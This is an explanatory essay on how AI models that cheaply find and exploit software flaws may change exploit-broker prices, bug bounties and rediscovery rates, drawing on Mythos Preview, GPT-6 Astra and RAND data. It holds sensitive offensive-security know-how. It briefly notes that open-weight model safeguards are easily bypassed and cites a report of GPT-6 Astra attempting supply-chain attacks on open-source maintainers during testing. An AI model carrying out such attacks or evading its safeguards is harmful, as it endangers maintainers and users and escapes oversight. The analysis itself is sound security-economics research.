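# What falling discovery costs do to vulnerability markets and bounty programs for AI flaws

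## What AI has made cheaper in finding and exploiting flaws

A vulnerability, or security flaw, is a defect in software that lets someone do what its owner meant to prevent. An exploit is working code or a method that makes use of one. Whoever finds a flaw can report it to the software's maker, sometimes for a reward called a bug bounty, or sell it to a broker, a company that resells exploits, mostly to governments. The finder can also attack someone with it or keep it secret. AI has made flaws much cheaper to find, which changes what each of these choices pays.

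The discovery cost of a flaw is everything a finder spends to get one confirmed vulnerability, including failed searches, false alarms, and the hours spent sorting false alarms from real flaws. Published figures usually cover less. Some include only the cost of the successful search, and others give the cost of a report that nobody has checked. These figures aren't comparable, though they seem to be because people call all of these things "a bug".

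*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) distinguishes five products of vulnerability research. A suspicion is a report from a model or scanning tool that a defect may exist. It becomes a confirmed flaw when the software's maintainers accept it as a security problem. A proof of impact shows that an attacker could reach the flaw and gain something from it. A reliable exploit chain combines flaws and techniques to break into real, defended targets consistently. An accepted fix is a repair that the maintainers have reviewed and shipped.

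A defect can stall at any of these stages. The AI company Anthropic used its model Claude Mythos Preview to find a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a library that nearly every large video service relies on. The flaw is real, and FFmpeg's maintainers had missed it for years, but Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, who ran the search, think it would be hard to build a working exploit from it (*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, 2026).

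### Why checking dominates the bill

For a confirmed flaw, the formula of Pesoli and colleagues is:

> cost per confirmed flaw = (cost of generating candidates + cost of validating them) ÷ (number of candidates × share that are real)

In an invented example, a model produces 1,000 candidate flaws at $2 each, checking each one takes $75 of an expert's time (45 minutes at $100 an hour), and 5% turn out to be real. The campaign costs $77,000 and yields 50 flaws, or $1,540 per flaw. If the model were free, the cost per flaw would fall only to $1,500. If half the candidates were real, it would fall to $154. If an automatic check costing $1 per candidate replaced the expert, it would fall to $60, even with 95% of the candidates wrong.

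The later products cost more because each one takes extra work and fewer flaws qualify. Suppose the finder in this example spends $500 on each of the 50 confirmed flaws to check whether an attacker could use it, and finds that an attacker could use ten. The total rises to $102,000, or $10,200 per proof of impact, although the search costs the same as before.

One large family of flaws can be checked automatically at almost no cost. When a program reads or writes memory it should not touch, a testing tool called Address Sanitizer can detect the error as it happens. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues had encountered no false positives in their FFmpeg work. Logic flaws, such as a login page that admits the wrong person, do not trigger this kind of alarm, and the team acknowledges that it cannot validate them nearly as well. Discovery costs have therefore fallen unevenly, and the headline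 figures come mostly from flaws that are easy to check.

### What the measured costs count

The most quoted price is under $50, for the run of Mythos Preview that found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw lets an attacker crash a machine remotely. But Anthropic could not know in advance which run would succeed, and it paid just under $20,000 for a thousand runs. Those runs also produced several dozen other findings. Pesoli and colleagues read "several dozen" as 24 to 48, which puts the average cost at no more than $417 to $833 per finding.

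Even that average leaves out the contractors Anthropic pays to check reports by hand. They gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of 198 reports, which suggests that a high share of the reported flaws were real, at least after the model had filtered its own output.

The cost of finding a real flaw depends on what counts as real, as a scan of the Firefox browser shows. Anthropic's earlier model Opus 4.6 scanned nearly 6,000 of the browser's files in two weeks, and the company sent 112 reports to Firefox's maker, Mozilla. Mozilla accepted 22 as vulnerabilities, 14 of them of high severity. Pesoli and colleagues therefore count 19.6% of the reports as real, while Carlini and colleagues write that all 112 were true positives. Both can be right, since a defect can exist without being a security problem, but the choice changes the cost per flaw by a factor of five. Neither company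 published what the search cost. Pesoli and colleagues calculate that checking the reports added between $255 and $2,545 to the cost of each accepted vulnerability, assuming that each report took half an hour to two hours to check, at $100 to $250 an hour.

Mozilla later credited Mythos Preview with finding 271 of the security bugs it fixed in Firefox 150, 180 of them high-severity. Mozilla ran the model inside its existing bug-hunting system, which generated tests, removed duplicates and carried each finding through to a release.

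Flaws are cheaper to find in less carefully written code. In May 2026, researchers from the security firms TrendAI and CHT Security described a system that searches plugins, or add-ons, for the website software WordPress. In 72 hours it found more than 300 critical zero-days, which are flaws that have no fix yet, usually because the software's maker does not know about them. Help Net Security's *$20 per zero-day is already the WordPress plugin reality* puts the average cost at $20 per flaw and reports that a person then spent 30 to 60 minutes verifying each one. At the hourly rates above, verification added $50 to $250 per flaw, several times the cost of the search.

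The $20 per flaw is probably a loose average. At that rate, 300 flaws would cost $6,000. The project's log shows 222 million tokens (the units of text that AI companies bill for), so the price would be about $27 per million tokens, which is more than Opus 4.6 costs even for output. Steven Yu of TrendAI also warned against applying the figure to other software, because many plugins are written by lone volunteers with no security budget.

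WordPress itself is a much harder target, but finding an exploit for it cost about the same. In July 2026, a researcher at the security firm Searchlight Cyber used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to find an exploit chain that lets an outsider with no account run code on a standard WordPress site. Searchlight Cyber's *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (2026) puts the cost at $25. The firm's later post, *wp2shell* (2026), adds that the search took about ten hours and that WordPress's core code had not had a flaw of this kind for almost a decade. According to Techzine's *GPT-5.6 Sol discovered a wp2shell exploit in ten hours*, the team adapted a prompt OpenAI had published for a mathematics problem, allowed at most four agents, and told them to work for at least six hours.

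Still, $25 is the cost of a successful run, like the $50 for OpenBSD. Nobody has counted how many other people used a model to search WordPress for flaws and found none.

### From a flaw to a working exploit

Until early 2026, models were much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Anthropic spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts to have Opus 4.6 turn Firefox flaws into exploits, and got two. Both were crude and worked only in a test setting with some of the browser's protections removed. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it got 181 working exploits, so there were far fewer failed attempts to pay for per exploit.

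Known flaws are the easiest to exploit because the published fix shows an attacker where to look. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known flaws in Linux, the operating system that runs most servers. The model picked 40 as promising and built working exploits for more than half of them. The more elaborate of the two exploits the team described in detail combined two flaws, took under a day and cost under $2,000. The team says this kind of work has usually taken a skilled researcher days to weeks. If failed attempts cost about as much as successful ones, counting them would at most double the price. A bigger limitation is that the attacker must already have an account on the machine, and the machine must grant a permission that most hardened systems turn off.

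AI has also sped up the work that follows the first break-in. The security firm Calif built a follow-up to the WordPress exploit that takes an attacker from running code inside the website to controlling the whole server. In *The WordPress Chain Massacre*, Calif estimates that a skilled operator would normally need a few weeks for this. Calif did it in less than an hour with OpenAI's coding agent Codex.

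The broadest test so far measured a whole intrusion. The UK government's AI Security Institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defenses and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into the network in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The median cost was $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, so there are no failed attempts to add to its cost, which makes the figure easier to interpret than most. However, the conditions favored the attacker. The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error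 gave the model a head start (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026).

| What the money bought | Cost | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| One crash flaw in OpenBSD (Carlini and colleagues) | under $50 | the successful run only |
| Several dozen findings in OpenBSD (same) | under $20,000 | 1,000 runs, without human checking |
| Several flaws in FFmpeg (same) | about $10,000 | several hundred runs |
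| One flaw in a WordPress plugin (Help Net Security) | about $20 | average over 300+ flaws, without human checking |
| An exploit chain for WordPress itself (Searchlight Cyber) | about $25 | one ten-hour run |
| A crude Firefox exploit (Pesoli and colleagues) | about $2,000 | two successes in several hundred attempts |
| A Linux exploit from one known flaw (Carlini and colleagues) | under $1,000 | one success, half a day |
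| A Linux exploit from two known flaws (same) | under $2,000 | one success, under a day |
| A break-in to Zero Energy by GPT-6 Astra (Constantin) | $429 | median of 11 completed runs, 42.6 hours |
| A break-in to Zero Energy by GPT-6.2 Astra (same) | $168 | median of 12 runs, 15.4 hours |

These prices will not stay limited to the few companies that own the strongest models. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports the AI Security Institute's estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, now trail closed ones on cyber tasks by four to seven months. The gap was previously six to ten months. Open-weight models are also much cheaper to run, and users can easily get around their safeguards.

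### The steps that have fallen least

Checking suspected flaws has become cheaper, but by less than searching for them. The WordPress plugin system tested each suspicion against a live copy of the software, which removed more than 80% of the false positives, but Yu still called human review the main bottleneck. Agents get stuck when a test needs a working payment key, a user account or a code sent by text message. In other cases, a person has to decide whether a suspicious feature is intentional. The auditing firm zkSecurity sells an AI auditing tool and so has little reason to criticize such tools, but it admits in *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap* that its AI auditors missed flaws the firm later found. It also expects validation to become the bottleneck.

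Fixing flaws lags further behind. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, describes a test in which ten combinations of AI models and coding tools tried to repair 63 real crashes. The best got about 71% right, up from about 52% a year earlier. But around a fifth of the patches passed every automated check and were still wrong. Some enlarged a block of memory to stop it overflowing without correcting the miscalculation that caused the overflow. The researchers had to read all 630 patches to find these errors, which is the kind of labor AI was supposed to save.

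When Anthropic published its Mythos Preview results in April 2026, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities it had found. That figure is limited evidence about cost, because the findings were only weeks old and Anthropic was deliberately passing them on slowly.

Strong defenses also still make flaws harder to exploit. Mythos Preview found several flaws in Linux that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it had not exploited any of them. Carlini and colleagues expect defenses to weaken if they only make an attack tedious, because a model can keep working through tedious steps, but they expect defenses that impose a hard barrier to remain important.

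### Is a chain against a hardened phone still scarce?

Pesoli and colleagues predict that production-grade exploit chains will remain a separate, expensive good even as suspicions of flaws become almost free. An up-to-date phone is the hardest test of this prediction, because a remote attacker typically has to get in through a message or web page, escape the sandbox (the enclosure that keeps an app away from the rest of the system), and then take over the kernel (the core of the operating system).

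The prediction has already failed for out-of-date phones because an exploit leaked. Schneier on Security's *DarkSword Malware* (2026) describes an exploit chain that uses six flaws to attack iPhones running iOS 18.4 to 18.7. Several groups were already using it, and a version appeared on the open internet a week after researchers identified it. AppleInsider points out that fully updated iPhones are safe from it. Fixing even one of the six flaws would have broken part of the chain.

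The best evidence that exploits for current phones are still scarce comes from the company Irregular, which tests models on real products with no planted flaws. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its successful runs were substantially cheaper. The difficulty labels are imperfect predictions, since GPT-6 Astra did better on "Hard" challenges (39%) than on "Medium" ones (30%), but neither model solved any challenge in the top tier, "Elite", and GPT-6 Astra had no success against fully hardened targets. Its best result on an up-to-date phone was a real zero-day that allowed an app with read access to text messages to alter or delete them as well, which is far short of control of the phone.

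Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of exploit writing. The model scored 39.0% on a version of the test rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

The phone-security company iVerify argued in May 2026 that finding flaws in iOS has become cheaper, but that models cannot learn the techniques for turning them into working exploits because those are unpublished trade secrets. That argument has since weakened. Apple spent five years on Memory Integrity Enforcement, a defense built into its M5 computer chips and A19 phone chips. *Claude Mythos Helped Researchers Exploit Apple’s Flagship Security Feature* (Witts, 2026) reports that a small team at Calif, working with Mythos, got past it on an M5 Mac in under a week. *Security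 researchers use Anthropic’s Mythos AI model to crack Apple’s macOS* (beSpacific, 2026) describes the result as a privilege escalation built on two bugs, which means the attacker must already be running code on the machine.

Carlini and colleagues worked with the model to build a web page that gives an attacker write access to the kernel of any visitor's machine. They did not name the browser or the operating system.

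None of these results is a remote takeover of an up-to-date phone, so the claim that such exploit chains are scarce still stands, but the evidence for it is weaker than at the start of 2026. Anyone who had such a chain would have good reason to keep it secret. People working with AI have also now demonstrated most of the parts separately, on a Mac and in a browser, so the claim now depends on how hard it is to combine them into a chain that works reliably on a phone.

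## What the price of an exploit pays for

The WordPress exploit chain that Searchlight Cyber found for about $25 could have sold for far more. Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates that resells exploits to institutional clients, lists a price of $500,000 for an exploit that runs code on a WordPress server, according to TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege*. A seller has to recover the production cost to avoid losing money. The price a buyer will pay depends on what the access is worth and who else could supply it.

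Pesoli and colleagues write the price as a function of five factors:

> P = f(U, S, X, R, A)

U is usefulness to the buyer, S is scarcity, X is exclusivity along with operational demands such as reliability, R is legal and disclosure risk, and A is the availability of substitutes. Production cost affects the price only indirectly, by limiting how many people can supply the exploit. Since the paper does not specify f, the formula lists what affects the price but cannot be used to calculate it.

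### How little of the price is labor

The best evidence on how much labor an exploit takes predates AI-driven discovery. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study from the research organization RAND, covers a private collection of about 200 zero-day exploits. Threatpost reports that the median exploit took 22 days to develop, 71% took 30 days or less, and the slowest took two and a half years.

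If one person worked eight hours on each of those 22 days, at the $100 to $250 an hour used earlier for expert time, the median exploit cost $17,600 to $44,000 in labor. That excludes the work of finding the flaw, because RAND counted only the time after the developer had an exploitable one. Ablon and Bogart found that the buyer often decides the price, however long the work took. One research firm told them it charged three to five times the published prices of Zerodium, the first broker to publish a full price list.

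### What the buyer gets

One exploit can have several prices. In 2007, the security researcher Charlie Miller described trying to sell a Linux exploit to the US government. One agency offered $10,000. Another offered $80,000 if the exploit worked on a particular version of Linux, and eventually paid $50,000 without that condition, according to *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), a compilation of about 150 prices. Miller's costs were the same at all three prices. The second agency would have paid roughly $30,000 more for certainty that the exploit worked on its target.

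An exploit's price depends only partly on how useful it is. Crowdfense offers $5 million to $7 million for a zero-click iPhone exploit chain, which takes over a phone without its owner doing anything, but only $100,000 for an exploit against a Cisco or Fortinet firewall. TrendAI considers firewall exploits underpriced because one can give an attacker access to a company's entire network.

Substitutes probably explain much of the gap. An intruder breaking into a company can use a flaw in another product, a stolen password or a deceptive email. Pesoli and colleagues cite figures from the telecoms company Verizon in which attackers got in through a vulnerability in 20% of breaches and through abused credentials in 22%. A government that wants to read one person's messages has fewer alternatives, because it cannot choose which phone that person carries.

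Buyers also pay for exclusivity. In 2024, a seller on a criminal forum asked one bitcoin for an exclusive copy of an exploit for Fortinet's software and half a bitcoin for a shared copy. TrendAI compares brokers' offers with the prizes at Pwn2Own, a hacking contest run by its Zero Day Initiative, which passes the flaws to the software makers for repair. Brokers offer 20 to 40 times the contest prize for a chain of phone exploits, but only two to five times as much for a home router exploit. Secrecy explains part of that premium, although contest winners also gain publicity.

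A buyer's exclusive access to an exploit does not last. *What Is a Bug Worth?* (Ellis, 2026) defines an exploit's value as the payoff a specific buyer expects from it, minus the costs of finding, building, maintaining and possibly exposing it. Maintenance is easy to overlook because it starts after the sale. Ellis estimates that, on well-defended targets, the cost of keeping an exploit working through software updates exceeds the cost of finding and building it within 12 to 18 months. If a victim detects the exploit, the buyer can lose more than the exploit itself, because investigators may identify who used it and learn to recognize similar ones.

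Trust also affects the price, because buyers generally cannot inspect an exploit before paying for it. *Introducing the Half-Day* (d'Antoine, 2026) notes that an exploit can also lose value while its seller waits for an offer. Staged payments are one way to share these risks. In 2013, the Italian spyware company Hacking Team agreed to pay $45,000 for an exploit against the Flash browser plugin in three monthly installments, with half up front. Paying in stages gives the buyer some leverage if the exploit soon stops working.

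Even a valuable exploit may sell for very little if buyers don't trust the seller. Positive Technologies' *Sale of a 0‑day exploit for iOS* (2026) records an underground listing from April 2026 for what the seller described as a full chain against iPhones running iOS 26.4.1. The seller asked $17,000 for exclusive rights, or $900 to $3,000 for a shared copy. If the chain worked, a buyer might have resold it to Crowdfense for about 300 times the exclusive price. A false claim, or one the seller could not prove, is a more likely explanation for the low price than AI having made iPhone chains this cheap.

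Legal risk can raise or lower an exploit's price. A seller may demand more for taking the risk, but a seller of stolen goods can't easily seek competing offers. Between 2022 and 2025, Peter Williams, an executive at the US defense contractor L3Harris, stole eight zero-day exploits and sold them to the Russian broker Operation Zero for about $1.3 million in cryptocurrency, according to Cybersecurity Help's *US sanctions Russian cyber broker Operation Zero*. That averages about $162,500 per exploit. Williams received a prison sentence of more than seven years.

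### Advertised prices since 2015

Most public prices are offers. The table combines figures from *Confirmed Historical Prices*, Reisinger's *How to Make $1.5 Million Hacking the iPhone and iPad* (2016), SC Media's *Crowdfense expands exploit acquisition program*, SecurityWeek, and Apple's announcement of its new bounties.

| Date | Buyer | Target | Highest offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | Zerodium | iPhone | $500,000 (briefly $1 million) |
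| September 2016 | Zerodium | iPhone | $1.5 million |
| January 2019 | Zerodium | iPhone or Android | $2 million |
| September 2019 | Zerodium | Android | $2.5 million |
| 2019 | Crowdfense | iPhone or Android | $3 million |
| September 2023 | Operation Zero | iPhone or Android | $20 million |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | iPhone | $5–7 million |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | Phone chain sent by text message | $9 million |
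| August 2025 | Operation Zero | iPhone or Android | $2.5 million |
| October 2025 | Apple | Zero-click iPhone chain | $2 million, up from $1 million |

Apple belongs in a separate category because it buys exploits to fix the flaws. Its bonuses can raise the top award above $5 million, for instance when an exploit chain also defeats Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for people at high risk of attack. Apple has paid more than 800 researchers over $35 million since it opened its program to the public in 2020. That averages about $44,000 each, so the top award is a poor guide to what a typical participant earns.

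A broker pays nothing on an advertised offer until it accepts an exploit. Operation Zero raised its offer from $200,000 to $20 million in 2023, citing high demand, and its founder, Sergey Zelenyuk, later cut it to $2.5 million. Some advertisers may be unable to pay. Krebs on Security's *Felons, Fraudsters Flog Offensive Cybersecurity Startup* (2026) reports that IRIS C2, a startup advertising million-dollar payouts, is run by two convicted felons whose earlier ventures included fake intelligence companies.

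*Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* puts actual payments at 30% to 70% of a broker's advertised maximum, a range it attributes to a 2022 academic study. The gap between Operation Zero's $20 million offer and the $162,500 average that Williams received proves little, because the offer was for a complete phone chain, while Williams was selling stolen tools that no legitimate buyer would accept. The compilation nevertheless treats that gap as the most important fact in the market.

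An exploit can also sell for more than the advertised price. In March 2016, the FBI paid the security firm Azimuth $900,000 for a way past the passcode of an iPhone 5C, when the broker Zerodium was offering $500,000 for an iPhone exploit chain. A broker's price list shows what the broker might pay a finder, and the final customer may pay much more.

### What has changed since discovery became cheap

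Crowdfense's price list still showed the 2024 figures when TrendAI consulted it in April 2026. Apple's top award was still $2 million in August, according to MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026). TrendAI includes Zerodium's last known prices only as a historical reference, so they provide no recent comparison.

On February 24, 2026, the US government sanctioned Zelenyuk and Operation Zero. The law firm Baker McKenzie describes this as the first enforcement of a US law against the theft of trade secrets by foreigners. The sanctions make it riskier to sell to one of the buyers advertising the highest prices. That could affect exploit prices even if AI had no effect on them.

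Some of Apple's smaller awards have fallen sharply. In December 2025, the Mac security researcher Csaba Fitzl noticed that Apple had cut its award for a full bypass of the Mac's privacy controls from $30,500 to $5,000. 9to5Mac's *Apple’s baffling bug bounty changes finally make sense* reports that awards for partial bypasses fell from $5,000–$10,000 to $1,000, and that awards for escaping the Mac's app sandbox halved to $5,000. 9to5Mac thinks Apple was preparing for a flood of AI-generated reports, because AI tools are good at finding such flaws. Apple has not given that reason, and it made the cuts four months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

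Bounties for common flaws are the only prices known to have fallen, while the advertised prices of exploit chains for phones have not changed. People who expect AI to make exploits cheap and people who expect the opposite can both cite this record.

### Must cheap supply lower prices?

The Internet Governance Project argues that bug bounties face a supply shock. If the cost of discovering a critical flaw drops from thousands of dollars to tens, the prices that sustained the bounty system will erode. Applied to exploits in general, the argument has four steps:

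1. AI makes exploits much cheaper to produce.
2. Cheaper production brings more sellers and more exploits to the market.
3. Buyers do not want enough additional exploits to absorb the new supply.
4. Sellers therefore compete, and prices fall.

RAND found that labor was at most $44,000 of a $1.5 million price, so saving the wages alone would hardly lower it. But RAND also named lack of supply as a reason for high prices, and supply was short partly because few people could do the work. If a model can do that work, the price can fall by much more than the wages saved, because the seller loses the premium for a rare skill.

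The argument is weaker for remote takeovers of up-to-date phones, since nobody has publicly shown that AI can build one. Cheaper discovery also may not increase the number of exploits for sale, because software makers can use the same models to remove flaws first. If they fix flaws faster than new ones are found, the supply of usable flaws shrinks. Apple fixed almost 90 vulnerabilities in iOS 26.6 and, according to MacRumors, credited Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex Security with finding some of them.

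Demand may also grow, because a government competing with its rivals may want more exploits as they become easier to obtain. Zelenyuk told reporters in 2023 that government customers sometimes pay as much as they can to get a product before others do, according to Cyber Security News. Zelenyuk was advertising for sellers at the time, however, and had a reason to stress how much buyers would pay.

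### Do high prices show that discovery is still scarce?

Vlcek, in *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, an essay for the security company AISLE, starts from the prices and reaches the opposite conclusion:

1. If discovery were becoming a commodity, new supply would push down the prices of the best exploits.
2. Those prices have risen, from $1.5 million in 2016 to $2.5 million in 2019 and $7 million to $9 million today.
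3. They rose while automated tools, including AI, were getting better at finding flaws.
4. Discovery is therefore not becoming a commodity.

Vlcek argues that people who give the same public model the same prompt find the same flaws, so those flaws are hardly exclusive and worth almost nothing. The valuable flaws are the ones only one party can find. Better tools change which flaws those are, but there are always some that others can't find.

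AISLE sells AI systems that find flaws, and the essay ends by offering readers an audit of their code. If public models can't find the valuable flaws, companies have a reason to buy AISLE's product. Vlcek has chosen the price evidence with a sale in mind, though that does not make the argument wrong.

The biggest problem with the price series is that it ends before the event whose effect it is supposed to measure. The $9 million figure matches Crowdfense's 2024 offer, made about two years before models such as Mythos Preview could reliably turn flaws into exploits. The series also mixes brokers and products, since the 2016 price was for an iPhone exploit, the 2019 price for an Android exploit, and the $9 million for an exploit chain delivered by text message.

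The rise is smaller when we compare offers from the same buyer. Crowdfense's top iPhone offer went from $3 million in 2019 to $7 million in 2024, or about 18% a year. At that rate it would have reached almost $10 million by 2026, but Crowdfense had not changed its price list by April of that year. A broker that advertises new prices every few years could easily leave its list unchanged for two, so this may not be an early sign of cheaper supply.

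Hardening could also explain the rise, because new defenses can make an exploit chain more expensive even as each flaw gets cheaper to find. In an invented example, a phone chain needs three flaws that cost $200,000 each to find and exploit, for a total of $600,000. AI then cuts the cost per flaw by 40%, to $120,000, but new defenses mean that a chain needs six flaws, so it now costs $720,000. Apple gave much the same reason for doubling its top award, saying that its new defenses had made exploits harder and slower to develop.

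Vlcek's conclusion is also broader than the evidence, which concerns finished exploit chains. Vlcek concedes that shallow flaws, and exploits for vulnerabilities already disclosed, have lost most of their value. This is close to the Internet Governance Project's prediction that the market will split, with automated scanning taking over the search for common flaws. Much of the disagreement is about whether "discovery" means finding a flaw or producing an exploit that a government would pay millions for.

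Apple's awards suggest that these are different goods. In the October 2025 announcement, Apple raised the top award from $150,000 to $500,000 for an attack that starts inside an iPhone app and defeats one of the system's deepest memory protections. Within two months, it halved the award for escaping a Mac app's sandbox. Both attacks begin by breaking out of an app, but the first goes much deeper into the system. Apple sets these awards itself, so they reflect what it wants researchers to work on and are only indirect evidence of what is scarce.

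### Price evidence that would separate the two views

The most useful evidence would be repeated sales of the same kind of exploit, against the same target and defenses, before and after early 2026. An older iPhone without Apple's newest memory defense would be a better test than the latest iPhone. If working exploit chains for the older phone became much cheaper while buyers still wanted them, cheaper supply would be the likely cause. If their price held up despite better AI models, Vlcek's argument would be stronger.

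Prices for WordPress exploits offer a more public test. Zerodium advertised $100,000 for one in 2019, and Crowdfense now lists $500,000. If other finders can repeat Searchlight Cyber's $25 run and Crowdfense keeps buying at $500,000, scarce labor can't be what supports the price. A price cut would favor the supply argument, provided that attackers had not lost interest in WordPress. An unchanged list price wouldn't be evidence either way unless Crowdfense was still buying at that price.

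Exploit prices could also fall because exploits stop working sooner, and prices alone would not test that explanation. D'Antoine, who runs the offensive research firm Margin Research, argues that AI has created a "half-day", an exploit for a flaw that the product's maker does not yet know about but that someone else's model will probably find soon. It is as useful as any other zero-day for a short time, then likely stops working. A buyer would pay less for it even if it were no easier to produce.

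| Cause | Price per exploit | Number sold | Price per month of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper supply | falls | rises | falls |
| Harder targets | rises | falls | rises |
| Shorter exclusivity | falls | may rise, as buyers replace dead exploits | stays level or rises |

If an exploit costs $6 million and works for a year, the buyer pays $500,000 a month for access. If a later one costs $2 million and works for four months, the price per exploit has fallen by two-thirds, but the monthly cost is the same. On a broker's price list, this would look like a collapse in prices. To tell whether access had actually become cheaper, researchers would need sale prices and the date each exploit stopped working, but brokers and their customers keep both secret. The emails leaked from Hacking Team in 2015 exposed real prices and payment terms, but they are more than a decade old.

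## How often two parties find the same flaw

An exploit loses its exclusivity when a second party independently finds the flaw it depends on. This is called rediscovery, or a collision. If the second finder reports the flaw, the software's maker can fix it, and the exploit stops working on updated machines. If the second finder keeps quiet, the exploit still works, but the first holder unknowingly has a rival.

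A rediscovery rate needs a time limit, because people will probably find any flaw more than once over a long enough period. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) point out in *Taking Stock* that researchers can observe rediscovery only from the time somebody first reports the flaw until the maker publishes a fix, because nobody gains much by reporting it again after that.

Duplicate reports are the usual evidence of rediscovery, but they are imperfect. One person may send the same report under two names, which inflates the count. A criminal who finds a flaw that somebody has already reported won't send a report, so that rediscovery isn't counted.

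Rediscovery also differs from depletion, in which the total stock of flaws in a program shrinks. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models the stock as a pool that new code refills while discovery and rewriting drain it. In a hypothetical program, new code adds 100 flaws a year, and others find each flaw at a rate of 0.1 a year. The stock settles at 1,000 flaws, and the average flaw stays secret for ten years. If AI raises the rate to 1 a year, the stock settles at 100 flaws, and the average flaw stays secret for one year. Finders report 100 flaws a year in both cases, so a steady flow of new finds is weak evidence of how long flaws stay secret.

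### Collisions in public records

Microsoft's security bulletins for 2002 to 2004 credited reporters for 182 flaws. Ozment's *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005) found that at least 14 of them (7.7%) had two or three independent reporters, and confirmed this from the reporters' own accounts. Three people reported one flaw between May 6 and July 7, 2004. Another flaw's second report came more than two years after its first, and Microsoft could record it only because it had still not released a fix.

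Herr and colleagues used a much larger sample of serious flaws from four software projects:

| Software | Period | Flaws | Reported by two or more parties | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| Total | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

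In the July 2017 version of their paper, Herr and colleagues put Chrome's rediscovery rate at 12.57% within 60 days, but they had relied on the duplicate labels in Chrome's bug tracker. Many of those labels marked repeat reports from one person or from ClusterFuzz, Google's automatic testing system. Herr and colleagues then checked the duplicates by hand, and the October 2017 revision put Chrome's rate at 6.9% within one month and 9.5% within three. Android's rate was 13.9% within one month and 20.2% within three.

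The revised count still includes flaws that both ClusterFuzz and an outsider found, which is reasonable because an attacker can run the same kind of tool.

All these rates are probably too low because the records are incomplete. Two teams found Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only one. A person connected with OpenSSL told the researchers that open-source projects may fix a flaw within seven days, which leaves little time for a second report.

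### Collisions with a private stockpile

Ablon and Bogart measured rediscovery from the holder's side, using 207 exploits from a private group that develops them. They counted how many of the underlying flaws outsiders had since found and made public. In a typical year, outsiders found 5.76% of the flaws in the group's stock, and in a typical 90-day period they found 0.87%. Over the full 14 years, the share was about 40%.

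They also estimated that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average, though a quarter lasted no more than a year and a half and a quarter lasted at least nine and a half years.

The yearly figure of 5.76% is hard to reconcile with the average life of 6.9 years. If exploits are lost at a constant rate, an average life of 6.9 years means a rate of 1/6.9, or 0.145 a year, which gives a 13.5% chance of losing a given exploit within a year. That is more than twice 5.76%. Part of the difference comes from how the figures were calculated. The 5.76% is a median across years, so a few very bad years hardly affect it. The stock used to calculate it also included exploits of uncertain status and others whose flaws had disappeared when programmers rewrote the code, while the estimate of average life excluded both groups. Someone who values an exploit on the assumption that outsiders find 6% a year may therefore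 overestimate how long it will last.

### Why the two studies disagree

The gap is widest over short periods. Within about three months, outsiders found under 1% of the private flaws, while a second party reported 9.5% of the Chrome flaws and 20.2% of the Android flaws.

Most of this difference probably comes from how the flaws entered each sample. Flaws in a bug tracker were found by people who report flaws, which makes it more likely that another such person can find them. RAND's sample consisted of private flaws that a specialist team had found and exploited, whether or not anyone else could have. Ablon and Bogart add that the two groups use different techniques, and that automated testing often finds different flaws than people do by reading code.

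Figures from the bounty company Bugcrowd, cited by Herr and colleagues, suggest that the most serious flaws are rediscovered less often. The rediscovery rate was 16.9% in the top severity tier, compared with 28.1% and 25.8% in the next two. Even 16.9% is far above RAND's yearly figure, so severity alone can't explain the difference.

Neither study measures how often two secret stockpiles contain the same flaw, though that may be the most important number for a government deciding whether to keep a flaw secret. Ablon and Bogart could detect a collision only after an outsider made the flaw public, and Herr and colleagues could detect one only when both finders reported the flaw.

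### Rescorla's argument from density

The computer scientist Eric Rescorla argued that rediscovery is so rare that reporting flaws may do more harm than good. The argument in Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), runs as follows:

1. People find flaws in roughly random order. The chance p that someone rediscovers a given flaw is therefore at most the number of flaws people ever find in the program divided by the number it contains.
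2. If the program contains vastly more flaws than people ever find, p is close to zero.
3. Reporting a flaw leads to a fix, but it also tells attackers about the flaw, and many users install fixes late.
4. Reporting therefore causes attacks that would probably never have happened.

If people find 50 of a program's 5,000 flaws, for example, p is at most 1%. Rescorla then compares the costs of speaking and staying silent. Reporting reduces the expected damage only if

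> p × (C_private + C_public) > C_public

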